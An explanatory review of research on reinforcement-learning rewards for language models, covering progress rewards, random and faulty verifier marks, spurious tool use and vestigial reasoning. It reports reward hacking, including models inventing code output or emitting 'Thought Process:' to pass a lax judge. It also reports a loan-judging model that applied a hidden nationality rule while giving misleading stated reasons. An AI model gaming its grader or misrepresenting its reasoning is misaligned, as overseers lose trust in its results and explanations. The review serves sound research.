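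Filtering for the tasks with the most varied rewards raised a PPO-trained model's success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. The filter made little or no difference on two math tasks, and it lowered GRPO's result on Frozen Lake by three points. Success fell when Frozen Lake was made more random, and the filter no longer helped at 80% randomness or more.

In the 100-choice example, half the attempts pass, so the rewards vary as much as they can. They would vary just as much if none of the choices mattered, so although learning requires varied rewards, the variation may come entirely from luck.

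### Rewards for progress

Two methods from 2026 add rewards during the attempt. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained search agents that could make up to 60 tool calls to answer a question. The training questions come with correct answers, so a frozen copy of the original model can calculate the probability of the correct answer given everything the agent has found so far. A tool call earns credit if it raises that probability.

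The method first calculates a gap d, which is large when the correct answer is unlikely and small when it is likely. The credit for a tool call is

credit = log(d before / d after)

If a search reduces the gap from 4 to 2, it earns log 2, or about 0.69. A repeated search that leaves the gap at 2 earns nothing. Opening a document that reduces it to 1 earns another 0.69. The total is log 4, however many useless searches the agent adds. Tao and colleagues also gave each call part of the credit for the next few calls, since a search may only find the link to a document that contains the evidence. With this change, the total is no longer guaranteed to stay the same when the agent adds useless searches. They combined these credits with the usual GRPO advantage, so an error in the final mark would still affect training.

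The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions with a fixed collection of documents.

| Training | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| Final reward only (GRPO) | 30.0% | 36.4% |
| GiGPO | 27.7% | 33.0% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 42.6% |

The final reward alone accounts for most of the improvement, even in attempts with dozens of actions. Giving credit to individual steps adds about six points, although small differences between single training runs could be luck.

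GiGPO did worse than GRPO here, but much better in Liu and colleagues' household tasks (86.1% compared with 72.8%). GiGPO needs different attempts to pass through the same situation, which is common in a small simulated house but probably rare in a long search, where each attempt gathers its own documents.

Increasing step credit sometimes lowered accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy fell to 31.1% when Tao and colleagues gave step credit too much weight, and to 28.9%, slightly below GRPO's, when they spread it over too many later calls. A document may also raise the probability that the frozen model assigns to the correct answer without giving the agent a good reason to believe that answer. And the method needs a known answer, preferably a short one, which a software project usually doesn't have.

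*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks where every part must succeed. If a problem has n parts and the model gets each one right with probability p, a final reward gives a useful signal whose strength relative to luck is proportional to p^(n/2). When p is 0.8, the model solves 1.2% of problems with 20 parts but only 0.013% of those with 40, and the longer problems take about 87 times as many attempts to give an equally clear signal. A long task is much harder to learn if its length also makes success rare, which it didn't in the 100-choice example, where the pass rate was always one half.

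Fu and colleagues' method, progressive point matching, divides a reference solution into intermediate results. The model earns a reward for each new result it reaches, and full credit if it reaches the final answer, even by another route. They tested two versions on artificial math problems of increasing length. One gave credit for progress to the whole attempt, and the other gave it to the segment where the model made that progress. In one comparison, another language model instead rewarded each part of the solution for being logically consistent.

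| Reward | Short problems (n = 8) | Medium problems (n = 16) | Long problems (n = 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical consistency of each part | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Progress, credited to the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Progress, credited to each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

At every problem length, rewarding logical consistency did worse than rewarding only the answer. A model can write correct statements that don't bring it closer to the solution. If such statements earn reward, adding them is proxy exploitation, and the more frequent rewards give the model more chances to learn it. The two progress rewards did much better on medium-length problems. On long ones, only the version that credited individual segments had a clear advantage.

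Rewards for progress can also favour the wrong strategy. Suppose the reference solution has nine intermediate results and a final answer, and an attempt scores one point for each of the ten it matches. A failed attempt that reaches all nine intermediate results scores 9, while a correct solution that takes a different route and matches only three of the ten scores 3. Giving every correct final answer the full 10 points fixes this.

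Fu and colleagues proved that their reward has the same best policies as the final reward if some policy almost always solves the problem. Without such a policy, the two rewards can favour different approaches. Suppose one approach solves the problem half the time and otherwise reaches none of the intermediate results, while another always reaches nine of them but never the answer. The first earns 5 on average and the second earns 9, so training with their reward would favour the second, even though it never solves the problem.

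Results on real competition problems were mixed. The model solved 51.0% of the 2025 AIME before training on a set of difficult problems, 53.5% after training with progress rewards, and 56.0% after training with GRPO. On HMMT, another competition, it solved 37.9% with progress rewards and 35.4% with GRPO. Progress rewards were more useful on problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, from which a model can learn very little with GRPO.

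## Language models trained with random or faulty marks

The 100-choice example assumed that the mark at the end of each attempt was correct. Real verifiers make mistakes, and researchers have tested how inaccurate the marks can be before training stops helping. The most extreme test assigned marks by coin toss.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, where it scored 49.4% before training. They used a different reward rule in each of several runs, including a coin-toss run in which every answer had a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, whether it was right or wrong.

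| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the original model gave most often | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Marking answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct marks. On average, it should have produced none, because right and wrong answers both had an average advantage of zero. The pushes should have cancelled out, like those on the 99 irrelevant choices.

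The results depended heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models trained on coin-toss marks improved little or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, flawed marks changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct marks worked clearly better.

### A habit the model already had

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It had no way to run the code, so it made up the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with coin-toss marks, as many as 95.6% of its answers contained code. If each style had kept its original accuracy, the increase in code answers alone would have raised the score from 49.4% to 59.5%, nearly half of the gain.

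Shao and colleagues also produced the habit without training, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but cut the score of a Llama model, which never wrote code on its own, from 36.8% to 15.2%. Even meaningless filler text in the prompt could raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score significantly, so 49.4% was a poor measure of what the model could already do.

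In the two-question test, this habit counts as useful behaviour that earns no reward, because the coin flip doesn't depend on the answer. The habit became more common even though training shouldn't have reinforced it.

### Whether clipping explains the gain

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of attempts. To keep these updates from changing the model too much, it uses clipping, which cancels further pushes on a token's probability once it has moved too far in that direction, typically by 20%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, but it can fall below its lower limit of 0.68, so GRPO cancels some of the downward pushes on this token and none of the upward ones. For a token that starts at 0.50, the limits are 0.40 and 0.60, and the cancellations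 in each direction roughly balance. Over many updates, the model's most likely outputs therefore become even more likely.

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although individual runs varied widely. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tried two training methods that lack this bias, and accuracy stayed flat under random rewards, whereas with GRPO it rose in one run and fell in another. On a simple problem they built with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, while an ordinary policy gradient did not.

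Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject this explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as clipping's contribution. This difference in size doesn't rule out the explanation, because when marks are assigned by coin toss the rest of the update averages zero, and a small contribution that is always in the same direction can outweigh it over hundreds of updates. The improvements without clipping are stronger evidence against the explanation, unless they were due to chance.

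Chen and colleagues think that a model's strength matters more. If n of 16 answers are right, correct marks give those answers a combined reward of n(16 − n)/16 above the group's mean, while marks set by coin toss give them zero on average. The difference is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are, which fits their finding that strong models train more steadily. But it is also 1.75 when only two are right. The formula can explain why a strong model suffers less, but not why it improves, because coin tosses don't favor right answers on average at any level of skill.

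### Memorised problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on problems from the MATH-500 test. They gave it the first 60% of each problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published in May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none this way.

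They wrote a program called RandomCalculation to generate problems that no model could have memorised. The problems are arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps, built from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others. The model improved steadily when the marks were correct. Marks assigned by coin toss made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

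The comparison isn't quite fair to the coin tosses. The answers have many decimal places, so a pass-or-fail mark would almost never reward the model. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for close answers:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(absolute error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

If the right answer is 100, then 100.5 earns about 0.75 and 110 earns 0.45, so the correct marks were much more informative than an ordinary verifier's. Marks assigned by coin toss still failed on clean problems, as the contamination account predicts.

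This account is compatible with clipping, because clipping favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, and a memorised solution consists of such tokens. Wu and colleagues propose this combination of memorisation and clipping. They also found that the original model scored far better without the required prompt format, so much of the apparent gain came from learning that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official ones, argue that a trained model should at least beat the score its original version gets with ordinary prompting.

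Memorized answers can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, although it stopped writing code when the problems had a new story. Chen and colleagues report that the MATH-500 score of a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random reward, before training broke down. They conclude that contamination doesn't account for such gains. But they also report that both the original Llama and the stronger model showed signs of contamination on that test.

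### The same coin tosses, different models

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training with random rewards improved models' performance on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the models can't have memorised. They used two saved versions of one OLMo model, one from the end of its general training on text and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had switched to more carefully chosen and task-focused text. The researchers had each version write a set of answers, assigned the answers random rewards, and trained both versions on both sets. They repeated each of the four combinations 16 times.

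| Version that wrote the answers | Version in training | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Final accuracy in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from exactly the same answers and rewards. The number of right answers rewarded by luck was also the same, so it can't explain the difference, although Chen and colleagues' theory would require it to. Something about the model being trained must matter too.

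In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem, but never went above 23% when the whole prompt was random. The instruction apparently brought out mathematical behaviour, which some updates then strengthened by chance.

They use "reachability" to mean the level a model can reach with a given kind and amount of training, and they propose measuring it with random reward. Early in OLMo's development, even correct marks barely helped. Later, correct marks worked well while random marks still helped little, and eventually some runs with random marks also reached high accuracy. A model's score before training on marks can hide these differences. Two versions that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with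 correct marks.

The best runs give a misleading picture of what random reward usually does. In the row of the table that ends at 80.0%, the best run accounts for more than 90% of the total gain, and the other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. A developer would also need a test with known answers to find the best run, and that test would supply the information about correctness that the random rewards lacked.

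### Bringing out ability or teaching it

Shao and colleagues took their results as support for a view that several papers had put forward, including one by Yue and colleagues in 2025. According to this view, reward training brings out abilities a model already has rather than teaching it to reason in new ways, at least at the scale of openly published work. The revised *Spurious Rewards* warns more specifically that large gains from random reward may not reflect a real improvement in capability.

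Random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so any ability that appears under it must come from the model and its prompt. Correct marks may still teach a model more than random ones do. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with correct marks used code more often at first, then gradually less as it got better at reasoning in words. They read this as a sign that the model was learning something real.

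Researchers often test the view by comparing the trained model with many attempts by the original. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) report pass@k in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* for two models they trained on arithmetic with correct marks. The figures for the original models come from the better of two sampling settings.

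| | One attempt | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B before training | 53.3% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B after training | 85.6% | 91.0% |
| OLMo3-7B before training | 28.3% | 81.0% |
| OLMo3-7B after training | 93.5% | 96.2% |

After training, the Qwen model was much more reliable but solved slightly fewer problems in 16 attempts than before, while the OLMo model improved well beyond what it could originally solve. Wu and colleagues found that a Qwen model improved more than a model from another family. After training with correct marks on RandomCalculation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better than the best of 16 answers from its original version, but a Llama model did not.

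Results like OLMo's favour the view that training teaches new abilities, but they don't settle the question. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has an 85% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row. An ability may therefore have been present before training but too rare to show up in 16 attempts. The distinction may matter little to users, since an ability that appears once in a hundred attempts is of limited use until training makes it common.

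Poor marks can also reduce the range of problems a model can solve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a study that used the model's own most common answer as the answer key. Across three models, 21.6% of problems went from solvable to unsolvable and only 0.7% went from unsolvable to solvable, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose.

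### When most marks are right

A coin toss is the limiting case of a verifier that makes random mistakes. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and b the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then earns a on average and a right answer earns 1 − b. The gap between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With a perfect verifier, J is 1. If a share q of the group's answers are right, the average mark is a + Jq. Subtracting this baseline gives right answers an average of J(1 − q) and wrong answers an average of −Jq. Correct marks would give 1 − q and −q, so random errors multiply both averages by J.

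For example, a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a J of 0.7. If half the answers are right, a right answer scores 0.35 above the baseline on average, compared with 0.5 under correct marks. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which further changes the size of the updates. The random variation in the marks stays about the same, so the number of attempts needed for an equally clear signal grows roughly as 1/J².

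| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Attempts needed, relative to correct marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | about 2 times |
| 25% | 25% | 0.5 | about 4 times |
| 40% | 40% | 0.2 | about 25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 60% | 60% | −0.2 | training favours wrong answers |

Verifiers used in practice differ widely in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite one comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.9. A language model that judged the same kind of answers rejected 16.2% of right ones and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.5. Rule-based checkers often reject right answers over trivial differences in format, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2".

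Some models can learn from marks with many random errors. In a 2025 study by Lv and colleagues that the survey describes, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the marks reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct marks. It learned nothing with half the marks reversed, as the formula predicts. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could complete many MATH-500 problems from memory, which is a reason for caution about these scores. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of the marks reversed, although J was still 0.4, a level at which the formula predicts only slower learning.

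How the errors are distributed also matters. When Plesner and colleagues reversed all the marks in 15% of groups, the best result stayed within two points of normal, but reversing 10% of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They used a fixed training budget, so slower learning led to lower final scores. Part of the loss may also have come from training without clipping, since restoring clipping in a short test recovered about six points.

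J also doesn't show which kind of error the verifier makes. In code generation experiments by Rad and colleagues, training with correct marks gave a score of 20.8. A J of 0.3 gave 16.0 when most errors were right answers marked wrong, and 14.6 when most were wrong answers marked right. But OLMo3-7B's results in the next experiment show the opposite pattern.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied what happens when marking errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. They chose sums of three to six numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because they could always compute the correct mark. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps using DAPO, a close relative of GRPO. At each step, the model made four attempts at each of 64 new sums.

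They then added one kind of error at a time to the perfect verifier. Random errors reversed a fixed share of the marks. Systematic errors depended on the answer's content. In some runs, the verifier rejected right answers that used a common formatting symbol. In others, it accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one or contained a particular word. The table gives accuracy on 500 new sums.

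| Marks in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random half of wrong answers accepted | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random half of right answers rejected | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Right answers rejected if they used the symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Wrong answers accepted if within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any answer accepted if it contained "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
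| Any answer accepted if it contained "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and wrongly rejected answers mostly slowed learning, and the models usually ended close to the performance they would have reached with correct marks. When the verifier rejected answers with the formatting symbol, the models stopped using the symbol and then learned the sums. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every right answer in English, so its false-negative rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that confused the language detector.

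Accepting near misses caused a plateau. By about step 50, the verifier accepted almost every wrong answer the models gave. Nearly every attempt then earned the same reward, so the models had little left to learn from. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The models put it at the start of their answers and mostly still worked through the sum.

Rewarding "python" caused a collapse because the models wrote code, invented its output and gave that as the answer, instead of just adding the word to a normal solution. On the sum above, the model in the paper's example answered −33.054, but the right answer is 79.637. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same habit of inventing code output went along with higher scores on MATH-500.

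An honest solution can be at a disadvantage. In one group of four attempts, for example, two use invented code and are wrong, and two work through the sum in words, one of them correctly.

| Attempt | Correct mark | Advantage from correct marks | Mark if "python" always passes | Advantage from those marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Code, wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
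| Words, wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Words, right | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.58 |

The advantages of the two attempts in words add up to +1.15 with correct marks but −1.15 with the faulty ones, so training on the faulty marks discourages the only approach that produced a right answer.

In the two-question test, relying on either trigger word counts as proxy exploitation.

### Predicting which errors do damage

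To explain why one word caused a plateau and the other a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a pattern's conditional advantage as the average advantage that correct marks would have given to all attempts containing the pattern. In the four attempts above, the conditional advantage is −0.58 for writing code and +0.58 for working in words.

They then ran a separate training run for each of dozens of short phrases that OLMo3-7B already used in 5% to 15% of its answers. In each run, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

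| Phrase that always passed | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with right answers led to a plateau even when they were fairly rare, because they spread along with the correct solutions. For phrases associated with wrong answers, the result depended on how common the phrase was. "Let me verify" was rare enough that the model learned to do the sums without it, and the faulty rule became harmless. "Reason step by" appeared twice as often, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

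An error in marking can therefore be harmless for one model and seriously damage another. Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so it was never rewarded for the word, even though the word passed. But accepting near misses, which had only caused a plateau in the other models, made this one collapse at most settings. It could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding closeness did little to improve it.

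A lower verifier error rate at the start doesn't guarantee a better result either. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at first than when it accepted them on both sides. Training still went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the marks pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

Training went better when the error was less reliable. When "python" passed only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models didn't exploit it. The models may have been able to recover because working through the sum earns more reward than the trigger once it succeeds more often than the trigger passes.

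Egashira and colleagues also tried using the correct verifier on some steps. Using it on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays but only slowed the collapse. Using it on every second step prevented the collapse. In most cases the models kept the habit of writing the trigger but also learned to solve the sum, so the faulty verifier passed every attempt and produced no advantages. All the useful learning then came from the steps with correct marks.

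The results held across three random seeds and two other training methods, and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same pattern. However, the task separates the planted errors from everything else unusually cleanly. A real verifier may have several weaknesses, and nobody knows in advance which phrases or habits will trigger them.

### Exploitable errors outside the laboratory task

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies they surveyed that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so the two works aren't fully independent. But the survey also covers verifiers with weaknesses that nobody had planted. In one study, a language model serving as the judge tended to accept answers that only began like reasoning. After another model was trained against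 this judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

Errors that a model can't trigger do less harm, even if they are systematic. In one study, test suites that accepted some wrong programs raised the training reward without changing accuracy on other tests. In a study by Zhu and Kang, the answer key contained wrong answers that the model itself had given. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. A method that corrects for known rates of random error didn't help there because these errors depended on the question.

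A developer who checks a verifier only before training may miss dangerous errors, because the model's answers change as it learns. Training with one far more accurate verifier improved results by only 0.8 points over training with a simpler one. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking correct marks alongside the training rewards. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* adds that researchers should run random-reward training as a control and test several families of models.

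The second recommendation matters because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Defences against exploitable errors are also poorly tested. Only seven studies tried them during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models.

Nearly all this evidence comes from short tasks, most of them in mathematics. The arithmetic experiment limited answers to 2,048 tokens. In a search that ran to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi found audits of the verifiers for long agent tasks but no study of how their errors affect training. Even purely random errors would mean that an agent needed many more attempts to learn such tasks. In the 100-choice example, an agent needed 1,600 attempts for the decisive choice to stand out clearly. If the verifier reversed a quarter of the marks at random, J would be 0.5, and the agent would need 6,400 attempts.

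## Needless tool calls and leftover reasoning in language models

A model can learn useless habits even when the verifier grades every answer correctly, because the reward reinforces everything the model did in a successful attempt. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a habit in a model that could search the web and run Python code.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions, which usually call for a search, and half were math problems, which usually call for code. In each run, they added an irrelevant tag to every question of one kind. For the factual questions, the tag was a made-up web index number, the word "reference" in brackets, or an instruction to put the final answer inside a pair of markers. The reward depended only on the final answer.

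The researchers then gave the trained model math problems with and without the tag. The model had trained on math problems from DeepMath, but GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was new to it. The table shows how often the model searched the web, which these problems don't require.

| Tag on factual questions in training | DeepMath, no tag | DeepMath, with tag | GSM8K, no tag | GSM8K, with tag |
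|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index number | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Answer format | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| "Reference" | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. In models trained without tags, adding one never raised the search rate by more than 1.8 points.

Needless searches can go unnoticed if only accuracy is measured. The web index number tag caused the most needless searches on GSM8K, but accuracy was only 1.4 points lower with the tag than without it. The differences were larger for the answer-format tag, with accuracy 8.6 points lower on DeepMath and 11.8 points lower on GSM8K. Searching may not be the only cause, since the same instruction also lowered DeepMath accuracy by 5.2 points in a model trained without tags.

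Searching was useful in training because every tagged question was factual. The model's superstition is its reliance on the tag. In training, a model that uses the tag to decide whether to search earns the same reward as one that uses the question itself, so the reward doesn't favor either. The environment is wicked in Hogarth's sense because tagged math problems appear in later use but not in training.

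Tagged math problems can correct this, though more tagged factual questions wouldn't. The answer-format tag raised searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points when none of the tagged questions were math problems, and by about 12 points when 10% or 20% were. At 30%, the effect disappeared. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

### Why only some tags worked

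The researchers also tried the reverse, putting code-related tags on the math problems. The tags were a header from a Python notebook, the opening line of a Python script and the word "code" in brackets. None of them clearly taught the model to run needless code on factual questions. The script line raised Python use by 5.2 points on one set after training, but it had already raised use by 3.4 points before training.

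Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model had learned. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on math stayed between 45% and 50%. They swapped the tags to check whether the wording mattered too.

| | Tag on factual questions, which the model learned | Tag on math problems, where it made little progress |
|---|---|---|
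| Search-related tag | Searches on math rose by 7.7 to 39.2 points | Python use on factual questions changed by −1.2 to +2.2 points |
| Code-related tag | Searches on math rose by 0 to 3.5 points | Python use on factual questions changed by −0.3 to +5.2 points |

The model came to rely strongly on the false cue only when it was learning to use the tool and the tag suggested that tool. This fits the way GRPO works. As searches begin to lead to reward, training strengthens them along with whatever prompts them, and a tag that already suggests searching is more likely to be strengthened too. If the model isn't getting better at using Python, there is no growing use of Python for the tag to become associated with.

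But the evidence that learning plays a role comes from comparing just two tasks, which also differ in subject and tool. A stronger test would use code-related tags in a run where the model improves at math. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents may become more vulnerable to false cues as they become more capable. Their results could also mean that agents are vulnerable mainly while they are improving, since GRPO assigns zero advantage to every attempt when a model always succeeds, which leaves it little opportunity to pick up a new cue.

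A penalty for unnecessary tool calls, which is a form of process feedback, removed the habit. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 points for each unnecessary one. Necessary calls added nothing to the score, so the agent had no reason to make more of them. The tag then raised searches by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on tagged GSM8K problems was about 92%, compared with 82% to 86% without the penalty. Yang and colleagues report these results only for math, so the results don't show whether the agent still searched when it needed to. Under this penalty, a right answer with three unnecessary calls also scores −0.5, which is less than a wrong answer with no unnecessary calls.

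### Reasoning that went along with success

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also include text that doesn't help. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), a LessWrong post, Caleb Biddulph argues that outcome rewards reinforce whatever reasoning accompanied success, whether or not it helped. Some of this text may remain after it has stopped being useful.

Biddulph's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), in which Andy Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge invented loan applications. The model wrote its reasoning and then recommended approval or rejection. It earned reward for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans, but nobody told it this rule. It earned a smaller reward for using the right format and none for the content of its reasoning.

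The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but it never gave nationality as a reason. In one pair of applications, the researchers changed only the nationality of a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model called the deficit a minor concern when he was Canadian and a sign of financial strain when he was American.

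In Biddulph's explanation, the model approves some Canadians by luck early in training, giving irrelevant reasons, and the reward reinforces both the approvals and the reasons. The model also learns internally to connect nationality with the answer. Once it can do this reliably, reasoning that mentions the rule gets no more reward than reasoning that doesn't, so training has no particular tendency to replace the old reasoning.

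Biddulph predicted that the trained model would give similar answers without its reasoning. Arditi tested this by forcing the model to answer immediately.

| Condition | Answers that followed the nationality rule |
|---|---|
| Model writes its reasoning first | 99.5% |
| Immediate answer, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Immediate answer, instructions that ask only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

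Guessing would give about 50%, so the model kept between 48% and 63% of its advantage over guessing. Biddulph attributes the loss to the unfamiliar situation, since the model had always written its reasoning during training. Changing the instructions improved the result, which gives this explanation some support.

An experiment in Arditi and colleagues' original post suggests instead that the model does use its reasoning. They took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality, kept that reasoning fixed, and switched the nationality in the application. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas nearly all should have changed if the model were ignoring its reasoning.

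The two results are compatible. The model could often apply the rule without writing anything, but when it had written a favourable or unfavourable assessment, it usually followed that assessment. Nationality determined whether the assessment was favourable. The stated reasons were misleading, but the text still helped determine the answer, so "vestigial" is too strong.

Removing the reasoning also lowered the reward, so the reasoning doesn't count as superstition in this trained model. As with the game-playing agents that waited in a corner, a fairer test would be to train the model for a while without it.

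Another of Arditi and colleagues' results fits Biddulph's account better. They tried other hidden rules, based on features such as age, education and income, and checked how often the model openly used the relevant feature in its reasoning. Training tended to make this more common if it had correlated with right answers beforehand, and rarer if it had correlated with wrong ones. For example, a model will naturally treat a high net income as a reason for approval, which leads to more right answers if the hidden rule does the same and more wrong answers if the rule is the opposite. The changes were mostly small, and the researchers call these results preliminary because it was hard to judge whether the reasoning used a feature.

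### Objections to the argument

A commenter on Biddulph's post doubted that useless reasoning would survive if training combined a strong length penalty with purely outcome-based rewards and the test cases resembled those in training. The commenter suspected that each known example did not meet one of these conditions.

Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove the useless text, and had said so in a footnote to the post. But such a penalty is technically a form of process feedback, and Biddulph warned that it could encourage models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. One reply in the discussion was that the loan model would probably write nothing at all under the penalty, whereas leftover reasoning at least gives some clue to how the model once approached the task.

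The commenter's example of unfamiliar test conditions was an Anthropic experiment in which models used leaked answers without admitting it. Someone questioned this example in a reply, since the model seemed to have been trained in the same environment. The third objection applies to an OpenAI experiment that penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. It is a weak objection to the loan experiment, where the rewards covered only the answer and its format, and the test applications resembled those in training. But the forced answers were unfamiliar, so the second objection does apply to the evidence that the model could manage without its reasoning.

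### Training the model without reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, carried out the fairer test on a larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and algorithmic problem, using rewards for the answer alone. To measure how much the reasoning mattered, they cut it off after each token and calculated how likely the model then was to give its original answer:

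importance = average over k of D(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability of that answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T is its probability after all the reasoning. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different the two probabilities are and is zero when they're equal. A low score means the answer was largely settled near the start.

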